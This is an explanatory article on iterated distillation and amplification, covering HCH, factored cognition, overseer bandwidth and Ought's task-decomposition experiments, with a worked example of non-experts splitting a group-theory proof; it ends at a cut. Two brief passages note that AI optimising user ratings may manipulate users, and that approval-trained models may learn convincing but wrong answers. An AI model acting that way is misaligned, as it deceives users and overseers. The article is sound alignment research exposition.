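# High-Bandwidth Human Overseers and Competent Task Decomposition in Iterated Distillation and Amplification

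## What is iterated distillation and amplification, and what does the overseer do in it?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no human can carry out or judge alone. In the amplification step, a person called the overseer answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants and combining their answers. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same final answers quickly and without help. That model becomes the assistant in the next round. Paul Christiano introduced IDA as a route to AI systems that are both very capable and aligned, meaning that they try to do what the people in charge of them want. He and two colleagues published experiments on the method in 2018, while he was at OpenAI.

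The proposal only works if hard questions come apart into pieces that such assistants can handle, and researchers still disagree about whether they do.

### The missing training signal

Training a model requires some way to tell good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what can provide this training signal. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a human can supply the right label for an image. Neither source is available for tasks the paper describes as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or keeping a large computer network secure. One person cannot do these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to judge whether someone else is doing them properly.

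The two obvious workarounds are both poor. One is to wait and see how the economy has grown after several years of a policy, or how a city's transit system is doing a decade after it opened, but such feedback is too slow to learn from for most purposes. The other is to train on a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

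*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes IDA's target as tasks that humans can neither solve directly nor write a suitable reward function for. Their announcement, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, adds that humans must already have a high-level understanding of how to approach the task and be able to solve easy instances of it reliably. IDA needs both to begin its first round.

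### Two rounds of the loop

Christiano and colleagues work through the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. At the start, the model's output is random, so the overseer effectively works alone. She answers the questions she can manage without help, such as what interest the city would pay on a loan of a given size. The model trains on these question-and-answer pairs until it can answer such questions itself.

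In the second round, the overseer has to work out which design would cost more, which is a harder question. She asks the model what comparable projects cost to build, how much maintenance costs each year and how much borrowing would add. She decides how to weigh the replies and writes an answer. The model then trains on the question and her final answer, without the steps in between. Once it can answer cost questions directly, she can ask it a single question about cost in the third round, when she compares the two designs overall on cost, usefulness and risk. OpenAI describes the same progression in a short account, from small tasks to slightly larger ones that humans break into pieces the existing models can already solve.

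In practice, Christiano and colleagues run the steps in parallel rather than in separate rounds. They also train a second model to predict which subquestion the overseer would ask next and how the overseer would combine the replies, so that a human doesn't have to work through every example. The training questions also have to cover the subquestions, because a model trained only on comparisons of transit systems would be no use for answering a subquestion about interest rates.

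A calculation shows why repeating this process could make the model much more capable. Suppose the overseer asks ten subquestions each time and the model matches the team perfectly. After the first round, the model does the work of one person. After the second, it does the work of eleven, the overseer plus ten assistants worth one person each. After the third, it does the work of 111 people, and after the sixth, 111,111. Nobody assembles a team of that size, because each new example takes one overseer and ten calls to the current model. Real models fall short of a perfect match. The finished model also doesn't have to follow the steps the imaginary team would take, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't.

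IDA closely resembles the method behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a slow search calls a neural network many times and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. The rules of Go settle who won, but IDA has no such outside check. The overseer's main job is to supply the standard for a good answer. For a question about transit, that standard is implicit in how she splits the question and weighs the replies, which involves facts and also value judgements, such as how many months of roadworks a faster commute is worth. As the model improves, she can delegate more of the work, eventually even the choice of subquestions, but the standard still comes from her.

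Some writers now also use "IDA" loosely for training language models on the results of their own longer reasoning to improve them. In this usage, the amplification comes from extra computing time, and no human has to delegate anything.

### HCH and factored cognition

Christiano uses an idealisation called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", to ask how capable the loop could make the system. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree with no fixed depth. HCH is well defined only once we specify who the human is and how long each copy gets to think. Time spent waiting for replies doesn't count towards a copy's thinking time.

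If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy does any work. HCH is useful only when Hugh answers what he can and passes down questions smaller than the one he received. In the discussion under the post, a reader gives the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but he sees that he could with three lemmas, so he asks a copy to prove each one. The copy with the first lemma does the same, and so on until a copy receives a statement it can prove directly. The copies then pass the proofs back up. If the questions are circular, the definition does not determine what HCH would answer. paulfchristiano concedes this in the same discussion and adds that somebody would have to rule out any bad solutions.

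HCH sets an upper limit on what IDA could accomplish, which *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes as what the overseer could do with copies of herself to delegate to. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) points out that reaching this limit would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training, so a real model might still fail at a task that HCH could solve. If even HCH's unlimited tree could not solve a task, more rounds of training to match it give no reason to expect success.

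Whether the tree could solve a given task is a question about thinking, and only indirectly one about machine learning. The assumption that it could is called factored cognition. On this assumption, people can solve hard problems through many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking, done by workers who do not see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project page of a non-profit that set out to test the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment. With fifteen minutes and a computer, you could look up facts and do some calculations, but you could not say much about supersymmetry breaking if you had never heard of the field. The experiment then lets you hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own but so fast that the replies arrive at once. Every copy then gets 100 assistants too, and so on. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, you still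 could not do.

This assumption has a weak and a strong version, which are easy to confuse. For a single round of IDA to be worth doing, Christiano and colleagues need only the weak version, that a human and several copies of the model do better than one copy. Ten copies, which may work one after another, would be enough if they managed a 10% improvement, since the model can learn from that. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite career concerns and office politics, which the copies don't have, so the weak version seems safe to grant.

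Capability keeps rising only if the improvement occurs at every level. Hubinger gives the stronger condition that the human must always be able to break a task she cannot solve into easier ones. She may be carefully chosen and trained, so the condition need not hold for just anyone. The success of organisations is much weaker evidence for this condition, because a firm that designs transit systems employs engineers with years of training, while nobody in a tree of fifteen-minute workers gets to spend years on the problem.

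### Why the overseer works in short stretches

The main reason not to give each worker ten years is that the model needs many recorded examples of the overseer at work. Ten years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year, comes to 20,000 hours, enough for 120,000 ten-minute examples. A single ten-year example would teach the model very little and would take ten years to collect.

Another reason is that the only concrete way Ought knows to turn deliberation into training data is to record explicit actions in narrow contexts. Such records miss the hunches a person develops after working on a problem for a year. Someone who started ten minutes ago has had little time to form hunches, so a record of what she read and wrote captures nearly everything there is to copy.

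Splitting a problem may also be easier to learn than solving it. Christiano and colleagues used toy algorithmic tasks, with a program standing in for the human, and needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training on correct answers. They expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions, and thought that modelling a human overseer might require a high-quality language model. Such models are now common, so the number of human examples needed is presumably less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2018.

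A drawback of giving each worker less time is that more of the thinking must fit into the questions and answers they exchange. The overseers that Saunders describes get between fifteen minutes and a day.

### Answers or scores

The overseer and her assistants can write answers and train the next model to reproduce them, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification. Alternatively, they can score answers the model proposes and train it to earn high scores, which Hubinger calls approval-based amplification.

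In general, HCH is the limit of only the imitative kind. The limiting tree consists entirely of humans if the team demonstrates answers, but humans alternate with models if the team scores them. Each model is trained to give answers that the human below it will approve of, and that human consults an older model. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about how such a tree behaves. The models might learn to write convincing but wrong answers, and the system would look better than it is where the faults take years to show.

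Scores may still carry more information than demonstrations, because people often recognise a good idea that they would never have come up with. A model that is free to propose its own answers may also find arguments that no human would have produced. The overseer could recover HCH by scoring each answer on how close it is to what she would have said before seeing it, but that would seem to lose most of these advantages.

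The choice matters because the people behind IDA lean towards using rewards in important applications. Christiano and colleagues trained on demonstrations, but they suspect that many such applications would instead learn a reward function from the team. paulfchristiano likewise guesses that a reward-based version of HCH can probably match the capability of the underlying learning algorithm, and that a prediction-based version probably cannot. If he is right, the form of IDA more likely to be competitive is also the one we can learn less about by reasoning about a tree of humans.

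### What the approach claims

The claim for the finished system is more modest than the talk of enormous trees might suggest. As Saunders reads Christiano, IDA would produce an aligned agent that is only as capable as some known machine learning algorithm that is not aligned. He is summarising another man's blog posts and warns that he could be mistaken. He also lists what Christiano does not claim, namely that the agent:

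- can directly solve every problem that a human can solve
- will never take a catastrophic action
- will never act on a misunderstanding of its user's commands or values
- could safely design its successors or improve itself
- will be more capable than an unaligned competitor.

The second and third items are part of a safety proposal because of what "aligned" means here. An aligned agent tries to do what its overseer wants, but it can still get the facts wrong or misunderstand what the overseer wants, as a well-meaning employee can.

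The first and last items have opposing implications for the division of tasks. The proposal may still succeed if some tasks can't be divided, since nobody promised that the agent would do everything a human can do. But the agent has to match what unaligned training can produce, and that changes over time. If ordinary training yields a system that solves advanced textbook exercises, an IDA agent that can't solve them falls short. Ordinary training now yields far more capable systems than it did when Saunders wrote.

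## What is a high-bandwidth overseer?

"Bandwidth" here means how much the overseer may read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, in which Saunders uses the term, describes a high-bandwidth overseer as a human who receives an input and has between fifteen minutes and a day to process it. On this description, she:

- takes any request that someone can write in natural language, and attempts to fulfil it
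- can look at as much of the input as she has time for
- can delegate parts of the task and look at the results
- is trying to be helpful.

The last item is Saunders's main requirement of her, and it concerns her motives rather than her skill. *Universality and security amplification*, one of the Christiano posts he draws on, describes cooperative behaviour as being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. A person can do all of that without knowing how to solve a differential equation.

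Saunders reconstructed this definition from an impression he got from many of Christiano's posts. He came to think that Christiano intends a low-bandwidth overseer, who may read only a small finite set of inputs, so he warns readers not to count Christiano's optimism about IDA as support for the high-bandwidth version. Overseers differ in bandwidth by degree. A commenter under the post describes a scale that starts with an unrestricted human, and thinks that our intuitions about what large groups of people can do apply less as bandwidth falls.

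Saunders says this overseer raises the problem of competent task decomposition, which is whether we can break tasks down into pieces of a reasonable size. His example is a textbook maths problem that someone has to solve in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material. An overseer who is trying to help may still split a task incompetently, handing out pieces that nobody can finish in time or whose answers don't add up to a solution.

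Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes a very similar person. It assumes that workers are well motivated, share the same background knowledge, and each have about fifteen minutes before leaving for good. The standard worker, whom Ought calls H, studied computer science at college and has no other special knowledge except what Ought teaches her beforehand. She reads a task at a terminal and types an answer. If she takes too long, the sender gets "timeout" instead.

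Some tasks obviously suit H, such as reading three sentences and saying whether the first two imply the third, but it's not obvious that advising someone how to do the most social good with $100,000 does. Ought considers it reasonable to expect that small tasks can't always be combined to do the work of large ones, because if they could, any task that involves years of human learning could also be done without that learning.

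### One session, from question to reply

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the term "workspace" for what the worker has in front of her. The simplest workspace contains a question, a space for subquestions and their answers, and a space for her reply. If the question is "What is 351 * 5019?", her contribution is to split 351 into 300, 50 and 1. She can then ask two other workers for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, and they send back 1,505,700 and 250,950. She asks a third to add those two numbers and 5,019, and replies with 1,761,669.

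Most requests come with more material than fits into a question. For example, one of Ought's sample tasks is to read a book and explain why someone in it did something. Suppose the book is a 120,000-word novel and the question is why a character left home. Reading the novel at 250 words a minute would take eight hours, but the worker has only fifteen minutes.

Ought's solution is the pointer, a link to some text that the worker can open or leave closed. Her question contains a pointer in place of the novel. If she opens it, she sees the first sentence and another pointer to the rest. She can also put the closed pointer into a subquestion, which passes the whole novel to somebody else without her reading any of it. Without pointers, the workers couldn't sort a list of a million items, because the first worker couldn't receive the list.

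Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for trying out such sessions, gives the worker four actions. She can ask a subquestion, rewrite her notes on a scratchpad, unlock a pointer, or reply. With the novel, a session might go like this:

1. She writes a plan on the scratchpad: find the chapter where the character leaves, find out what happened to him shortly before, and check whether he ever explains himself.
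2. She asks which chapter he leaves in, and attaches the pointer to the novel. This question goes to a new workspace, where another worker may divide the book among further workers.
3. The answer comes back behind a locked pointer. She can unlock it, or she can put it unread into her next subquestion, which asks what happens to him in the five chapters before that one.
4. She unlocks the answers she needs, decides which of the possible reasons is the most convincing, and replies.

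An overseer can save time by passing on an answer unread. In Patchwork, she can ask three questions in a row, each using the answer to the one before, and wait only when she unlocks the last answer. However, she can't catch a bad answer she doesn't read. In an example from Ought, one worker replies "I can't answer that question", and the next worker has to multiply seven by that reply.

A high-bandwidth overseer may open any of these pointers, limited only by time, though she doesn't have enough to open them all. If she doubts the summary of the chapter in which the character leaves, she can read the chapter itself.

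The worker also needs a limit on how much she delegates, or the questions could multiply forever. In Ought's taxonomy, each workspace has a budget of calls to workers. When she asks a subquestion, she decides how much of her budget it may use, and the system deducts only what the subquestion uses. If she has 1,000 calls and allows 300 for finding the chapter, but the search takes only 120, she has 880 left. Patchwork didn't have budgets, so its developers had to add a separate check against endless loops in its automated steps.

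Mosaic, a web app that Ought built for the same purpose, measured the budget in time, which a worker could use on her own workspace or pass down with a subquestion. According to Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018), workers generally had 90 seconds per workspace. Ought found that this made them frantic, perhaps making the problems harder than necessary, and became more optimistic about limiting how much they read and write. It suggested a limit of 400 characters, or about 70 words. This is much tighter than what Saunders has in mind, since his overseer can read as much as she has time for.

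### Whether the clock stops while she waits

Assistants in Ought's thought experiment reply instantly, but human assistants need as long as the worker does. If the time they take counts toward her fifteen minutes, everyone below her has to finish within that limit, and there is little point in delegating.

Ought considers three ways around this. The first is to stop her clock while she waits, but she can keep thinking about the problem and so get more than her fifteen minutes. The second is to stop the clock and replace her, so that one worker handles everything up to the first subquestion and another continues from the notes when the answer arrives. The third is to make her write in advance a simple program for combining the answers, which prevents her from changing her mind once she has seen them. Ought prefers the second, although it loses anything the first worker knew but didn't write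 down.

The same substitution lets workers ask follow-up questions. A worker who has learned the size of an American football field can ask "What about a soccer field?", and a new worker answers using the record of the earlier exchange. The "overseer" is then a set of notes that several people maintain in turn.

This complication mostly affects experiments with people. In IDA, the assistants are trained models, which may reply within seconds, so one person can complete a whole session. An experiment in which workers keep replacing each other is therefore harder than the overseer's job in IDA, at least in this respect.

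### A hundred assistants and nine seconds each

In Ought's thought experiment, the first 100 copies work 15 minutes each, for a total of 25 hours. If each copy has 100 copies of her own, the second level has 10,000 workers and the third has a million. In general, with *b* assistants per worker, *d* levels and *t* hours per session, the bottom level supplies *b*<sup>*d*</sup> × *t* hours.

| Levels of delegation | Workers on the lowest level | Hours of work there, at 15 minutes each | Hours of work there, at 8 hours each |
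|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 800 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 8,000,000 |

At 2,000 hours a year, 250,000 hours is 125 years of full-time work. The 10,101 people on the levels above add only about 2,500 hours.

But the overseer at the top still has fifteen minutes. If she spends all of it reading the 100 replies, she has nine seconds for each, enough to read about 37 words. She also has to read the question, think of 100 subquestions and write an answer. If she sets aside five minutes for those tasks, she has six seconds per reply, or 25 words.

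She can save some of this time by writing one instruction to be applied to every item on a list, such as every chapter of the novel, instead of writing 100 subquestions. She can also ask an assistant to summarise the other replies, but this adds a level to the tree and lets that assistant decide what she sees.

An overseer who takes in replies more slowly has to delegate less. If she needs a minute for each reply and five minutes for everything else, she can use ten assistants. A tree in which everyone has ten assistants reaches a million workers on the sixth level instead of the third. The amount of work at the bottom is the same, but anything discovered there passes through five people on its way to the top instead of two, and each of them may leave out something important.

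The overseer receives at most fifteen minutes' worth of text, or about 3,750 words, however large the tree is. Adding levels can improve which 3,750 words she gets but can't increase the number. This limit is no problem for some tasks, such as finding the largest of ten million numbers. Each worker on the lowest level compares ten numbers and passes the largest up, and the workers above do the same, so nothing needed for the answer is lost. The novel is harder, because a worker who summarises a single chapter has to guess which details will explain what happens later.

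The limit still applies when the workers are arranged in a line rather than a tree. Each worker receives the problem, the partial answer so far and the number of workers still to come, improves the answer and leaves. Ought points out that this works only if each worker has time to write her notes and her successor has time to read them.

### What a whole day changes

Saunders doesn't say whether his "day" means 24 hours or a working day. Even if it means eight hours, the longest session is 32 times as long as the shortest, and the overseer's situation is very different in the two.

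With 100 replies to read, she now has almost five minutes for each, enough to read about 1,200 words. If she keeps two hours for other work and spends five minutes on each reply, she can use 72 assistants, while the fifteen-minute overseer who gave each reply one minute could use ten. She could also read the entire novel, but that would take all her time. She would no longer need to split many of the tasks that a fifteen-minute worker has to split.

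An overseer with a day can also read the replies, see that she asked the wrong questions and ask better ones. With only fifteen minutes, she more or less has to accept her first division of the task. The chance to revise is especially valuable at the top of the tree because, as Ought notes, a mistake by the person there makes the overall answer wrong no matter how well everyone else has done.

Longer sessions make tasks easier to divide, but they also make the overseer harder to imitate, because there are fewer of them to learn from and they leave more of her thinking unrecorded. Ten years of one person's full-time work yields 80,000 sessions of fifteen minutes but only 2,500 of eight hours.

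"High-bandwidth" therefore covers claims of quite different strength. People who fail at a task in fifteen-minute pieces might still manage it in one-day pieces, so success with one-day pieces is little evidence that fifteen-minute pieces would work. Even a day is short compared with the time it takes to learn a subject. A commenter on Saunders's post points out that reading one chapter of a maths textbook doesn't give an overseer the concepts she needs for complicated problems.

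### Why Saunders likes this overseer

Saunders's first reason is common sense. Each overseer acts like an ordinary human, so he expects the whole system to approach problems as humans would. It would consider what people usually want, and its solutions would be easier to understand and less likely to contain weird surprises. He connects this with a more general optimism about AI that learns to reason from humans, and credits Daniel Dewey with some of the arguments.

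A low-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, sees only tiny pieces of a task. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that learning in small chunks produces an overly literal overseer who lacks a common-sense understanding of language and can't judge independently what the user wants and needs. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest flight to a funeral on Friday. An overseer who reads the whole request knows that a Saturday flight is useless, even at half the price, but a worker asked only to sort flights by price doesn't.

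In the same example, the argument is weaker for workers further down the tree. They may read everything they receive, but they receive only a subquestion, which may not mention the funeral. So the overseer's common sense helps most at the top, and further down it helps only if the people above pass on enough context. A commenter under the post objects that even tasks split into fifteen-minute pieces would need a lot of explicit reasoning, which undermines the idea that such a system would think as people do. The commenter doesn't regard this as a defect, because explicit reasoning that people prefer to their own intuition is generally better by their own standards. On this view, the system may be less human-like than Saunders hopes without being any worse.

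His second reason is that nobody would have to solve certain hard philosophical problems first. Some researchers, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have sought explicit theories of how an ideal agent should make decisions and learn from evidence. With a high-bandwidth overseer, assistants could instead summarise the relevant factors of a decision for a highly competent person, who may decide well without an explicit theory, as people do now. Saunders adds that this works especially if odd edge cases don't come up, and that it replaces the philosophical problems with difficult machine learning problems.

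## How might people who do not know the subject solve a textbook problem?

The textbook problem in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* would be easier or harder for fifteen-minute helpers depending on the exercise. For example, a standard exercise in algebra courses asks students to show that every group whose order is the square of a prime is commutative.

A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to give an element of the collection. One element, the identity, changes nothing when you combine it with another. Every element has an inverse that undoes it, and it doesn't matter where you place the brackets when you combine several elements. The order of a group is the number of its elements, and the group is commutative if *ab* = *ba* for every two elements *a* and *b*. For example, the whole numbers 0 to 8 form a commutative group of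 order 9 if addition starts again at 0 after 8. The eight ways of turning or flipping a square onto its own outline form a group that isn't commutative, because a quarter turn followed by a flip gives a different result from the same flip followed by the turn. This group isn't a counterexample to the exercise, because its order, 8, is the cube of a prime rather than the square of one.

Suppose the exercise comes from a 160,000-word textbook, and the overseer and her helpers are computer science graduates who have never learned what a group is in mathematics. They know what a prime number is and what counts as a proof. The result is easy to find online, so suppose also that they have only the book.

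### Reading the book first

Someone working a fifteen-minute shift doesn't have time to read the textbook before attempting an exercise. One reading at 240 words a minute takes about eleven hours, or 45 shifts, not counting any work on the exercise. Someone who stops to check every proof might read at a tenth of that speed and need 445 shifts. Using 45 readers in turn doesn't help much, because each takes what she has learned with her when she leaves. Even an overseer with an eight-hour day would get through less than three quarters of the book at 240 words a minute.

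The helpers could instead divide the book and summarise it. A helper who reads for ten minutes and writes for five can cover 2,400 words and summarise them in perhaps 100. The whole book then takes 67 helpers, whose summaries come to 6,700 words. That is too much for one person to read in fifteen minutes, so three more helpers each condense a third of the summaries to 100 words. The overseer receives 300 words, which is one word per theorem if the book proves 300 theorems.

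Most of these summaries would also be poor. The fortieth helper starts at word 93,600 and meets terms that the book explained much earlier. Like the worker who summarises one chapter of a novel, she can only guess what to keep. Splitting the exercise instead of the book gives the readers something to look for.

### Splitting the exercise

The overseer reads the exercise and recognises only the word "prime". She has a pointer to the book and to the chapter that the exercise belongs to, which is 8,000 words long. An imaginary session could consist of these six questions, each to a different helper:

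| Question | What the helper can open | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What do "group", "order" and "commutative" mean in this book? | The book | Three definitions in plain words |
| Which theorems in this chapter mention groups whose order is a prime or a power of a prime? | The chapter | Three theorems, copied word for word |
| What do these three theorems mean in plain words? | The theorems and the chapter | Three restatements |
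| A group has *p*² elements, where *p* is prime, and more than one of them commutes with every element. How many such elements can there be? | The book | Either *p* or *p*², with a reason |
| A group has *p*² elements, where *p* is prime, and exactly *p* of them commute with every element. Is that possible? | The book | No, with an argument |
| Does each line of this proof follow from the lines and theorems it uses? | The draft proof and the book | Yes, or the first line that fails |

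The second helper can't read 8,000 words in time, so she gives a quarter of the chapter to each of four helpers of her own. They are only looking for a phrase, which is much easier than understanding the text.

Suppose the three theorems are the following, once the third helper has restated them:

- If the order of a group is a prime, repeating a single element produces the whole group.
- If a prime *p* divides the order, some element other than the identity gives the identity when you combine *p* copies of it.
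- If the order is a power of a prime, some element other than the identity commutes with every element. The elements that commute with everything form the centre of the group.

The overseer can now check which of them apply. The first doesn't, because *p*² isn't a prime. The second applies but has no obvious connection to *ab* = *ba*. The third applies and is about commuting, but it guarantees only one element besides the identity that commutes with every element, and she has to show that they all do. She therefore asks how many such elements there can be.

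To answer that, the fourth helper needs Lagrange's theorem, which the search missed. By this theorem, the order of a subgroup (a part of a group that is itself a group) divides the order of the whole group. It doesn't mention primes, so nobody looking for "power of a prime" would have copied it out. The fourth helper finds in the book that the centre is a subgroup, and asks a helper of her own what the book has on the size of subgroups. The centre's order must divide *p*², so it can only be 1, *p* or *p*². Since the centre has more than one element, its order is either *p* or *p*².

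If it has *p*², every element commutes with every other and the exercise is finished. The overseer still has to rule out *p*.

### The idea that nobody can look up

The fifth helper has to decide whether a group with *p*² elements could have exactly *p* that commute with everything. No theorem in the chapter settles this directly, and she doesn't see how to begin. She could sensibly ask somebody to try the smallest case, in which *p* is 2 and the group has four elements.

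The person who tries it calls the two elements that commute with everything *e* and *z*, and the other two *a* and *b*. She notices that *a* commutes with *e*, *z* and itself, so it commutes with at least three of the four elements. She can't see what to do about *b*, so she sends back what she has.

The fifth helper then sees that the same count works for any prime. An element *a* outside the centre commutes with itself and with the *p* elements of the centre, so it commutes with at least *p* + 1 elements. She asks another helper whether the book has anything on the elements that commute with a given one, and he finds that they form a subgroup. By Lagrange's theorem, their number divides *p*². The only divisor of *p*² that is at least *p* + 1 is *p*² itself, so *a* commutes with everything and belongs to the centre, which contradicts the choice of *a*.

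The overseer assembles the replies into a proof. She writes *G* for the group, *Z* for its centre, *C*(*a*) for the elements that commute with *a*, and vertical bars for the number of elements:

1. |*G*| = *p*² is a power of a prime, so |*Z*| > 1.
2. *Z* is a subgroup, so |*Z*| divides *p*². Hence |*Z*| is *p* or *p*².
3. Suppose |*Z*| = *p*, and take an element *a* outside *Z*. The subgroup *C*(*a*) contains *Z* and *a*, so |*C*(*a*)| ≥ *p* + 1.
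4. |*C*(*a*)| divides *p*², so |*C*(*a*)| = *p*². Then *a* commutes with every element and belongs to *Z*, which is a contradiction.
5. Hence |*Z*| = *p*², and *G* is commutative.

The sixth helper gives each line to a different person to check, along with whatever the line relies on. The tree then has 19 people, who work for a combined total of at most four and three quarter hours. That compares well with the 70 people who would have produced a 300-word summary and no proof.

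The overseer barely finishes in time. If she takes a minute to write each question, reads 600 words of replies and spends five minutes on the proof, she has about a minute and a half left to read the exercise and decide what to ask. The session also went suspiciously well. She chose a search phrase that found the right theorem, and somebody two levels down thought of counting the elements that commute with *a*. People who don't know the subject could do both, but I wouldn't expect them to do so every time.

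### What makes a good split

A self-contained subtask is one that somebody can do without knowing the task it came from. Ought wants contributions to be "mostly context-free" in this way. Checking line 4 is an almost perfect example. The checker is told that a subgroup has at least *p* + 1 elements, that the whole group has *p*², and that the subgroup's size divides the group's size. She can confirm the conclusion without knowing what a group is or that the larger task is to prove one commutative.

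The question "Which of these theorems would help?" is not self-contained, because the answer depends on the exercise. The overseer can fix this by including the exercise in the question. This adds only a few words when the exercise is one line long, but many more when the context is everything a person has worked out over the past week.

People who analyse IDA have borrowed two further conditions, progress and preservation, from the theory of type systems, the rules that programming languages use to classify data. Progress means that a question is either easy enough to answer directly or splits into easier questions, where "easier" can mean that the answer takes less computation. In each split, at least one subquestion must be easier than the original and none may be harder. Finding the split and combining the replies must also each be easier than answering the original. Repeated splitting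 must end in questions that a person can answer directly, since questions that keep getting slightly easier might never become easy enough.

Even when the pieces meet all these conditions, they can take more total work than solving the problem directly. A student who knew the chapter might solve the exercise alone in twenty minutes, while the pieces might take hours. The extra time is acceptable in IDA as long as each session fits into fifteen minutes.

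Progress is most doubtful at the fifth question in the table, whether exactly *p* elements can commute with everything. This question is easier than the original exercise because the helper starts with more information, but it still contains the main difficulty. Members of a tree can seem to make progress while only rewording the hard part and passing it down. In this session, the hard part became easier only when somebody tried the case of four elements.

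Preservation means that the combined answer is as good as a direct answer to the original question. The overseer can violate it by splitting the question badly, even if every reply is perfect. For instance, she might rule out a centre of *p* elements but forget to rule out a centre of one element. She can also violate it by combining good replies badly.

Restating a theorem is especially risky. Suppose the third helper leaves out four words and writes that in a group of prime-power order "some element commutes with every element". This is true of every group, because the identity commutes with every element. The centre could then have only one element, so *C*(*a*) might have just *p* elements, and the argument about it would no longer produce a contradiction.

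Suppose she instead writes that all elements of such a group commute, so that the exercise seems to take one line. The restatement is false, as the eight symmetries of the square show, so the overseer's proof is bad even though the result is true. Anyone who checked only her conclusion against the answer in the back of the book would mark it correct. A checker who read the original theorem would catch the mistake, but one who saw only the restatement wouldn't.

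One can let each step change the meaning slightly instead of preserving it exactly, though small changes can add up over many levels.

### Harder exercises

This exercise has short definitions, and the theorem it needs is in the chapter. Many exercises lack one or both advantages.

Textbook definitions often depend on other definitions. "Centre" depends on "commute", which depends on the rule for combining elements, where the chain ends. Terms in later chapters have much longer chains. If each definition takes 20 words and uses three other unfamiliar terms, writing out a term in full takes 260 words for a chain of three layers and 7,280 for a chain of six. The second figure is about twice what a helper can read in a shift. The real figure would be lower because the same terms recur, but nested definitions are hard to think with at any length.

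Students get around this by practising until a term feels like a single thing. Helpers could instead work with a term's properties and leave its definition unopened behind a pointer, much as the person checking line 4 does with "group". For harder material, they might translate the relevant parts of the book into linked statements and ask whether one statement implies another. This resembles older AI research that tried to write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, without much success outside narrow domains. The tree's advantage is that it can use searches far too long for anyone to carry out, if a model can learn to approximate their results. It isn't clear how well this would replace a student's practice.

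A false start is harder to deal with, because people new to a subject may not recognise one. The overseer might notice that a group of prime order consists of repetitions of a single element, which makes it commutative, and wrongly guess that every group of order *p*² also consists of repetitions of a single element. That would finish the exercise, but two light switches provide a counterexample. You can do nothing, flip the left one, flip the right one, or flip both, and these four actions form a group of order 4. Doing any of them twice puts the switches back as they were, so no single action produces the other three.

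A student who has seen this group before would drop the idea immediately. The helpers would try to prove it, fail, and report that they ran out of time, just as they would for a true statement that was too hard for them. The overseer can ask someone else to look for a counterexample, and that person would probably find this one because it has only four elements, but in other problems the smallest counterexample may be enormous. The overseer can also delegate the choice of approach before she starts, but the people comparing the approaches don't know the subject either.

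The worst case is an exercise whose key idea isn't in the book. Suppose the same exercise came a chapter earlier, before the theorem about the centre. The helpers would then have to prove that theorem themselves. The usual proof sorts the elements into classes, putting *x* together with every element of the form *gxg*⁻¹, where *g*⁻¹ is the inverse of *g*. An element of the centre is alone in its class. Every other class has more than one element, and its size divides the order of the group. If the order is *p*², this gives

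*p*² = |*Z*| + (the sizes of the larger classes).

The size of each larger class is a multiple of *p*, and so is *p*². Therefore |*Z*| is also a multiple of *p*. It can't be zero, because the identity is in *Z*, so the centre has at least *p* elements.

Every line of this proof is easy to check, and somebody who already had the plan could split it into good self-contained subtasks. The hard part is thinking of the classes. A student who reaches the exercise in the usual way has solved dozens of simpler ones and may have seen the same trick work before. The tree could imitate this by solving the earlier exercises first and keeping the solutions, but somebody would still have to recognise which old solution resembles the new problem.

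### Whether IDA needs people to pass this test

IDA might succeed even if nobody could ever demonstrate that people with limited time who haven't read a textbook can solve something like its hardest exercise. A commenter under *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020), probably its author, asked whether this was possible.

The person who replied, most likely Rohin Shah, had drafted a summary of Harth's work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Shah created in 2018 and mostly writes himself. He agreed that IDA might succeed anyway. He didn't expect a few people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, and he didn't think Ought expected it either. As he remembered it, Ought had talked from early on about getting larger trees by automating how tasks are split, or by storing strategies for reuse, possibly with machine learning.

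Storing answers would help with some of the 19 people's work. Before giving a question to a new helper, the system would check whether anyone had already answered an identical one. Hundreds of exercises in the book need the definition of a group, but somebody would have to look it up only once. The question about exactly *p* commuting elements may never come up again, so stored answers would save little work on it. Automation or a larger tree would have to supply the idea, for example by trying many more approaches than 19 people can.

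According to the reply, Ought discussed such difficult tasks because it was looking for experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work. If a few dozen newcomers solved the hardest exercise in an advanced textbook, that would be strong evidence that such tasks can be split. But a defender of IDA could reasonably answer a failure by saying that the tree was too small, so the assumption is difficult to refute by experiments with people.

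## What could a very large tree of short-term workers do in principle?

A large enough tree could solve the exercise about groups of order *p*² without any worker having a good idea, because the workers could check every possible text until they found a proof.

### Trying every text

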